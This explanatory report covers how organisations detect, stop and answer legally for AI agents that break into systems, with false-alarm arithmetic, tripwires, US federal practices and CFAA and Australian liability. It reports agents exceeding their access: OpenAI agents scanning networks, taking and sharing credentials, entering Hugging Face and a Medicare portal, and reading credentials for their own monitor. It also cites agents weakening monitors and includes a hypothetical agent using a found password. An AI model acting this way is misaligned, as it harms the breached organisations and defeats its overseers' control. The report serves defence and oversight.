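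This kind of check runs before the action, so it can prevent harm that an alert to staff would only report. How much it prevents depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of dangerous actions, each independently. If it only blocks the call and lets the agent try again, an agent that makes ten attempts will get at least one past it about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). If the first flag pauses the run, an agent that needs five dangerous steps in a row will complete them about once in 3,100 attempts (0.2^5). Real misses are not independent, since a reviewer that misjudges one kind of action will keep misjudging it, but pausing still removes most of the agent's chances to learn what gets through.

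When many agents are running, a few missed actions can be enough to cause harm. If 700 agents each tried one dangerous action, the hypothetical reviewer would miss about 140. In July, agents could see one another's successes on the message board.

Neither replay can show how an agent would respond to a block, because the recorded actions are fixed. More data would not remove this limit. A live agent might stop, or it might switch to a method new to the monitor. A stronger test would run live agents, include intrusions that the monitor's makers had not seen, and report the false alarms and the time from the first forbidden action to the stop. A company buying a detection product could reasonably ask its supplier for the same figures.

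### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has also changed how staff must respond to alerts. It aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If paged staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, somebody would have had to show that the scan was a false alarm, but the responders had already established that it was real. Even so, staff might have decided that scanning was normal in a hacking test.

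A 30-minute response would have been fast enough for some steps in the chronology and too slow for others. On 19 July, the secrets were safe for another 160 minutes after the alert. On 11 July, Hugging Face's server disclosed its internal files at 04:38, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, an agent had posted the credentials in them on the message board. A pause at 05:08 would have been too late to keep the credentials private, but it would have come 11 hours before an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines.

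The rule also still relies on people. OpenAI is working on software to end a test when the people it pages do not respond within a short period, but the software was unfinished in August.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of language models. Its systems constantly produce security records, most of them harmless, and a model picks out the real signals. Only the connection between several records revealed the attack.

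AI also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face had agents analyse the whole log of attacker actions, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It then closed the flaws in its dataset processing and tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters.

Hugging Face probably still took about two days to detect the agents. It gives no time for its first alert, but its disclosure came out on a Thursday and dates detection to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. By then the agents had already gone from one worker to administrator access, which took them 13 hours. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

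Two days is quick compared with several other cases. The TechRadar piece lists delays that AI developers have acknowledged. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July went unnoticed for 72 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. The author's company sells security services and has an interest in such examples. Still, these cases illustrate that a fast response doesn't help when no monitor flags the incident.

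### Two hundred false alarms for every two real ones

Flagging more events would catch more intrusions, but it would also stop more honest work. With invented figures, suppose that a large company's agents carry out 20,000 runs a day and two of these are real intrusions. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs:

real alarms = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day

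false alarms = 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 a day

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, although the monitor classifies 99 per cent of runs correctly. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy six people full time. Those people would soon expect any alarm to be false. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 10,500. The assumption of two intrusions a day is also generous, because with fewer intrusions the number of false alarms would stay almost the same and a smaller share of alarms would be real.

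The company can tolerate a monitor like this if it reserves disruptive actions for stronger evidence. For example, one signal could block a single call, a second, different signal could pause the run, and the use of somebody else's credential could lead to revocation. Suppose the second signal appears in 10 per cent of false alarms and 90 per cent of real ones. Among the alarms with a second signal, suppose the evidence for revocation appears in 5 per cent of the false ones and 80 per cent of the real ones.

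| Response | False alarms a day | Real intrusions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Block one call | 200 | 1.9 |
| Pause the run and tell a person | 20 | 1.7 |
| Revoke the credential | 1 | 1.4 |

People now check about 22 runs a day, which takes one person five and a half hours. Most of the revocations are justified. However, some real intrusions never trigger the stronger responses, and the company then relies on the blocked call alone to stop them.

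These savings shrink if harmless runs often produce several signals at once. For example, an agent may be denied access repeatedly to a folder locked by mistake and then search through other folders. The company would have to measure how often this happens from its own records.

Blocking calls can also cause the misconduct it is meant to prevent, because an agent whose legitimate work is blocked by a false alarm may then try something prohibited. At the rates that Chen and colleagues found in their blocked programming tests, 200 wrongly blocked runs a day would produce about eight requests for something clearly prohibited, or one or two if the agents had an accepted way to stop. The message to the agent should therefore state that the block is deliberate and explain how to ask for a review.

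Tripwires avoid much of the problem. A company can leave a false password where no legitimate task would need it, and treat any attempt to use it as an intrusion. OpenAI is adding traps of this kind to its research network. If only one harmless run in 100,000 used the false password, the company in the example would have one false alarm every five days. Even if the trap caught only 40 per cent of intrusions, four in five of its alarms would be real. However, it would miss any agent that got in by another route.

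### Rules for the finance agent

The invented manufacturer's finance agent runs once a month, so a 1 per cent false alarm rate would mean about one false alarm every eight years. But the agent could act too quickly for a response to stop it. Reading the payroll folder takes one call, and the whole report might take ten minutes, so even a 30-minute rule would expire after the agent had finished. To stop it in time, rules must run before each action or be part of the systems it uses.

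Assume that the agent has the narrower access that the IT department designed, with its own account, a credential that lasts two hours and an allow-list of four systems. The department might then choose these responses:

| Event | Automatic response | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| One "access denied" | None, and the agent names the file in its report | Finance, in the report |
| Five requests for the same denied file | Block further requests for it and repeat the instruction to report and stop | Finance, that morning |
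| A second attempt to connect outside the allow-list | Pause the run | IT |
| Any other account logging in from the agent's machine | Pause the run and revoke the agent's credential | IT and the account's owner, at once |

The last rule compares the account's name with the machine the login comes from. A colleague's password would be valid on the file server, but nobody in the company has a reason to log in from the agent's machine under their own name. The rule can therefore be applied without judging the agent's purpose, and it will hardly ever be wrong.

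Revoking the agent's credential stops only the agent, because nothing else uses it. If the agent still used the department's old account, revocation would also stop several scripts, and a manager would hesitate to let software do it. Narrow access therefore limits both the damage an agent can do and the disruption caused by stopping it.

At worst, these rules would delay a report. They would not catch the agent opening the old copy of the rebate file, because the agent is allowed to read that folder and no system would refuse the request.

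### When the response makes things worse

Automatic action can turn a small fault into a large one. Suppose the manufacturer later runs 60 agents, and its ledger server fails for ten minutes and refuses every request. All 60 agents record repeated denials. If the software responds to repeated denials by revoking an agent's credential, it locks out all 60. The IT department needs five minutes to issue each new credential, so restoring all the agents takes five hours.

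Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) sees a similar danger when people respond to incidents. It warns in its incident-response framework that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more systems than necessary. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and to weigh isolation against the consequences of doing nothing.

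One safeguard is to cap revocations, for instance at five an hour without a person's approval. But when hundreds of agents misbehave together, as they did in July, a cap would leave most of them running. The manufacturer could instead let the software pause any number of agents and cap only revocations, because one command resumes a paused agent. However, an agent paused halfway through a set of ledger entries leaves the accounts wrong until it resumes.

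An outsider could also set off the alarms deliberately. For example, a supplier could hide a sentence in its invoice every month that makes the agent request forbidden files. The rules would stop the report each time, though that is still better than giving the supplier the files.

The other objection is that a capable agent may interfere with the system that is supposed to stop it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them. TechRadar's contributor notes that agents have weakened their own monitors before.

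The control therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. At the manufacturer, the file server, the login system and the network have to enforce the rules, under accounts that the agent cannot use. A rule that exists only in the agent's harness is much weaker if the agent can edit the harness's files. The file server's log is also better evidence of what happened during a run than the agent's own account, because the agent did not write the log.

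Software that watches agents is often an AI model too. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because people cannot read that much data. A model can read all of it, but an agent may be able to mislead a model in ways that would not work on a fixed rule. The finance agent's login rule cannot be misled in this way because it compares two names.

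### The American practices of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since issued advice on much of this. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but it adds that the practices "may also apply to deployers".

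The agencies recommend that an organisation write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, build the means to enforce it automatically, and be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. They also advise organisations to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them, and to run drills. Drills would suit the manufacturer, whose staff might otherwise face their first alarm years after the instructions were written.

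National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary, covers the later practices. Once an incident begins, the organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials they obtained. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs. People should verify the key facts, and any model used to check them should come from a different family from the one under investigation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should also cover the failure of a monitor or tampering with it. This keeps agents from running without a working monitor, but it also stops every agent whenever the monitor breaks down.

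The recovery practice addresses the mistake of 5 to 7 July. Before restarting its agents, an organisation should confirm that its monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record who decided to restart and what risk remained. In July, a replay would have confirmed that OpenAI had blocked the old route, but probably would not have revealed the new one. Johnson reports that the guidance also recommends involving senior executives in decisions to pause or restart, once they have heard the risks. That might have helped at OpenAI, where knowledge of the message board had not reached the people in charge.

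Deployers have to adapt these practices because a business differs from a test. The agencies define an incident as significant action that nobody instructed, and they treat an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction as instructed. That distinction is useful for studying how models behave, but a deployer cannot tell in the first minutes of an incident whether the agent is following an attacker's instruction, and the finance agent's credential needs revoking either way.

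The TechRadar contributor objects that the practices call for monitoring the model, harness, machine and network layers but leave out identity, meaning the accounts and keys through which an agent acts. OpenAI's experience supports this criticism, since the alert that finally led to the shutdown on 19 July was about unusual account activity. Identity may also be the easiest layer for a deployer to monitor, because the deployer controls its own login system even when a supplier runs the model.

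The guidance that CISA (2026) issued in May with the Australian Signals Directorate addresses deployers directly, but a company still has to choose its own thresholds. The manufacturer could test its thresholds with a harmless drill before the next report is due. Someone from IT would log in from the agent's machine with a spare account and time how long the agent's credential keeps working.

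## Who answers for the damage when a company's agent breaks in

Stopping an agent does not settle who pays for the damage it has already done. Suppose the example manufacturer's finance agent, still using the old shared account, cannot open the rebate file. It finds a password for a supplier's customer portal in the finance mailbox, logs in, copies the rebate figures and finishes the report by noon. The supplier later spends $60,000 on investigators and new credentials. Nobody at the manufacturer told the agent to log in or knew that it had.

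The supplier might blame the manufacturer, which deployed the agent, or the developer, whose model chose to use the password. It might also ask whether anyone committed a crime. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended, whereas a claim for compensation can rest on carelessness or a broken contract.

Hacking law is a poor fit if the agent breaks into its own company's restricted folder, because the company owns the system. Other duties still apply, since the folder may hold customers' personal data or terms that the company promised to keep confidential. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from unauthorised access. A company could breach that duty even if no one meant harm.

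### Why the deployer may have to pay

The deployer made most of the choices that led to the login. Evgeny Zaretskov, security chief at the software company SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that a company remains accountable when it uses an agent, because the company "decided what authority to give it". Lawyers look at the same choices. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) lists the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that a company gave its agent. The manufacturer let its agent read a mailbox it did not need for the supplier report, and could have removed that access in an afternoon.

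Mallesons' *Agentic AI* advises that organisations in Australia will in many cases be liable for what their agents do or fail to do, under contract, privacy, negligence and consumer law. In California, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a recent law generally prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. A claimant would still have to prove the rest of its case.

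### The developer's share

The California law also covers developers, and there are good reasons to hold them partly responsible. A deployer can narrow an agent's access but cannot inspect the training that made the model persistent. Greg Sadler, lead author of an Australian study of AI law, argues in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that regulation should assign each risk to whoever can best manage it. He compares making businesses answer for a developer's "black box" to making drivers install their own airbags. His study mainly concerned people misusing powerful models, but the principle applies at least as well to a model that breaks in by itself.

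On that principle, the developer would answer for the model's tendencies and the deployer for access and instructions. Responsibility will be harder to divide in real cases. If the manufacturer had told its agent not to accept errors for any reason, as Irregular told one of its test agents, the developer could fairly say that the instruction caused the login. Published test results, such as Anthropic's figures on how often its models try to cross a sandbox boundary, could help both sides by showing that the developer knew of the danger and that it had warned its customers.

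The best-known cases don't show how responsibility is divided between developer and deployer, because one company was both. OpenAI trained and operated the models that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

A contract can divide the cost in advance, but only between the companies that sign it. Suppose the manufacturer's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, $12,000. If the manufacturer has to pay the supplier $60,000, it can recover at most $12,000 from the developer, even if the model caused all the damage. Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* therefore advises directors to manage their contracts with both vendors and customers. The supplier may also have a contract claim if its portal's terms of use forbid logging in with somebody else's password, and such a claim usually doesn't depend on what anybody intended.

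### Intent in American hacking law

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. To sue under its provision on obtaining information, a company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The supplier's bill is well above that threshold, but intent is much harder to prove.

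Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that recklessness could fill the gap. Another clause punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. The three lawyers argue that a company might be reckless if it gave a capable model a hacking task, disabled its safeguards and left it connected to a network. But recklessness in this clause concerns only the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the unauthorised access.

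They also cite two older cases. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a court in Georgia ruled that car owners suing Porsche had adequately alleged intent over a remote software update that did unintended damage. But Morris and Porsche both meant to send software to other people's machines, whereas the manufacturer only wanted a report.

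Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations. If a person orders an agent to break in, the agent is a tool for the crime. If a person gives it a broad instruction, a court may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable and whether the company was wilfully blind, meaning it deliberately avoided learning the truth. If the agent does something nobody could have anticipated, intent is hard to prove unless the operator ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions. The finance agent falls somewhere between the second and third situations. As more intrusions are widely reported, deployers will find it harder to claim they were surprised.

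In August 2026 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no American court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, and Alston & Bird had found no criminal case under the CFAA about autonomous hacking by agents. A June 2026 executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, though it creates no new offence.

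### What the Perplexity ruling settles

The closest court decision is about online shopping. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can find and buy goods for its users, and in March 2026 a trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August, so law firm articles from before then, including those by Alston & Bird and Baker McKenzie, describe an order that no longer applies. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

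Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, reasoned that the CFAA concerns access by a person and that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Applied to the supplier's portal, this reasoning would suggest that the manufacturer accessed it, not the developer.

But Comet's users had their own Amazon accounts and had asked it to shop for them, so the court did not have to decide whether a user "intentionally" enters a system that the agent picked by itself. At the hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, another judge on the panel had asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Smith did not answer that question in the opinion, which he limited to the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court. He expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for civil wrongs such as negligence.

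The decision also depended on how Comet works. It runs on the user's machine, and Perplexity's servers send it instructions without contacting Amazon directly. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) concludes that companies operating such tools should avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites the tools visit. Many business agents run on a supplier's servers, which do connect directly, so their suppliers may face more legal risk. Where the agent runs is an odd basis for assigning responsibility, since the model would behave the same way on either machine.

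### Intent in Australian law, and a proposed offence

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data or unauthorised changes to data. Prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access or change, which the law firm Sparke Helmore expects to be difficult when a model acts outside its limits. People whose privacy a company has seriously invaded can now sue, but they may struggle to get evidence of what the company did and whether it was reckless.

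The Medicare intrusion has not led to a ruling either. The deputy prime minister said in September that it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later described the agent as having broken no current law, and reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of charges is therefore weak evidence about what the law covers.

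In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that developed a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would presumably no longer need to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. As described, the offence would cover developers but not a manufacturer that gave its agent too much access.

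### Eighty-four days

Breach-notification laws generally require an organisation to tell people when someone has accessed personal data it holds. All 50 American states have such laws, and Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to assess promptly whether a suspected breach qualifies. These duties mostly fall on the victim of an intrusion, because the victim holds the data. They do little to compel the company whose agent broke in to tell the victim.

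LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. The government plans to include one in a bill next year.

OpenAI told Australia on 10 September about an entry made on 18 June, 84 days earlier. OpenAI discovered the entry on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, so it took 54 days to find out and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

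The warning then moved slowly inside the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, reports that OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report vulnerabilities. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government's systems had not detected the entry, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the investigation would also examine why.

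This delay does not seem exceptional, since Manifold Security found a median of 70 days from first action to disclosure. Hal Lonas of the identity-checking company Trulioo told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepts that companies need time to fix weaknesses before they publish. Some victims may also have been warned privately before the public disclosure.

Most of the delay may come before anyone knows there is something to report. Within days of finding the evidence, Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had entered, but the earliest entries were about three months old. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. The firm also says the victims had not identified the activity themselves. In fact, Hugging Face had, though it could not tell whose agents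 were responsible.

### What late notice costs the victim

A stolen password or key works until somebody changes it or it expires. If a company replaces a key once a year, and an agent copies it at a random point in the year, the chance that the key still works 84 days later is 77 per cent:

(365 − 84) ÷ 365 ≈ 0.77

Replacing the key every 90 days lowers the chance to about 7 per cent, and a credential that lasts two hours would have expired long before. During the delay, other people may also find the key, and agents may share it, as they did in July.

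The victim also loses evidence. If it keeps access logs for 90 days and receives a warning 84 days after the intrusion, it has six days to save the records. A team that spent five of those days confirming the flaw, as Services Australia did, would have one left. Without logs, the victim cannot work out which credentials the agent accessed and may have to replace all of them, which interrupts every program that uses one.

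A useful notice therefore has to identify the credentials and systems involved and the times of access. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. That was helpful, but Services Australia still had to rely on OpenAI's reading of its own records. Companies can require better notice by contract. Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking whether agreements with model providers, testing firms and sandbox suppliers require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach the customer's. Such terms wouldn't help the invented supplier, which has no contract with the developer.

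### The records a deployer needs

When the supplier calls, the manufacturer will have to explain what its agent did and why. It needs at least five kinds of record.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity, including its account and the person responsible for it | Whether the agent or an employee logged in | Deployer |
| The exact model version, with its harness and settings | Whether the developer already knew of this behaviour | Developer or hosting supplier, unless the deployer saves it for each run |
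| The task, including standing instructions and the user's request | What the company intended, and whether its wording encouraged the intrusion | Deployer, or the supplier that hosts the harness |
| The access granted, with dates and the name of the approver | Whether the agent had more access than it needed | Deployer |
| The actions taken, including refused requests, alerts and approvals | What the agent reached, and which credentials the victim must change | Deployer, supplier and victim each hold part |

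Paul Cragg of NormCyber recommends in ITPro that companies keep system-level logs of everything the agent does, in a store the agent cannot alter. At the manufacturer, the mailbox log would record that the agent opened the old email, and the network log would record that it connected to the supplier's portal. A hosting supplier may delete its logs, so the contract should require it to preserve them once either side reports an incident.

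Somebody also has to read the agent's logs. Lowenstein Sandler calls logs that nobody queries "archaeology", because they prove what happened only after the damage is done. It recommends deciding who reviews the results, how often, and what triggers a closer look.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies document each decision about safeguards before making it, including the risks they considered and who approved it. These records can help a company defend itself against a charge of recklessness, but they could hurt the manufacturer if they showed that the agent had tried three other passwords in the spring and nobody had acted. Keeping no records would also be risky, because a court might treat a company that chose not to look for problems as wilfully blind.
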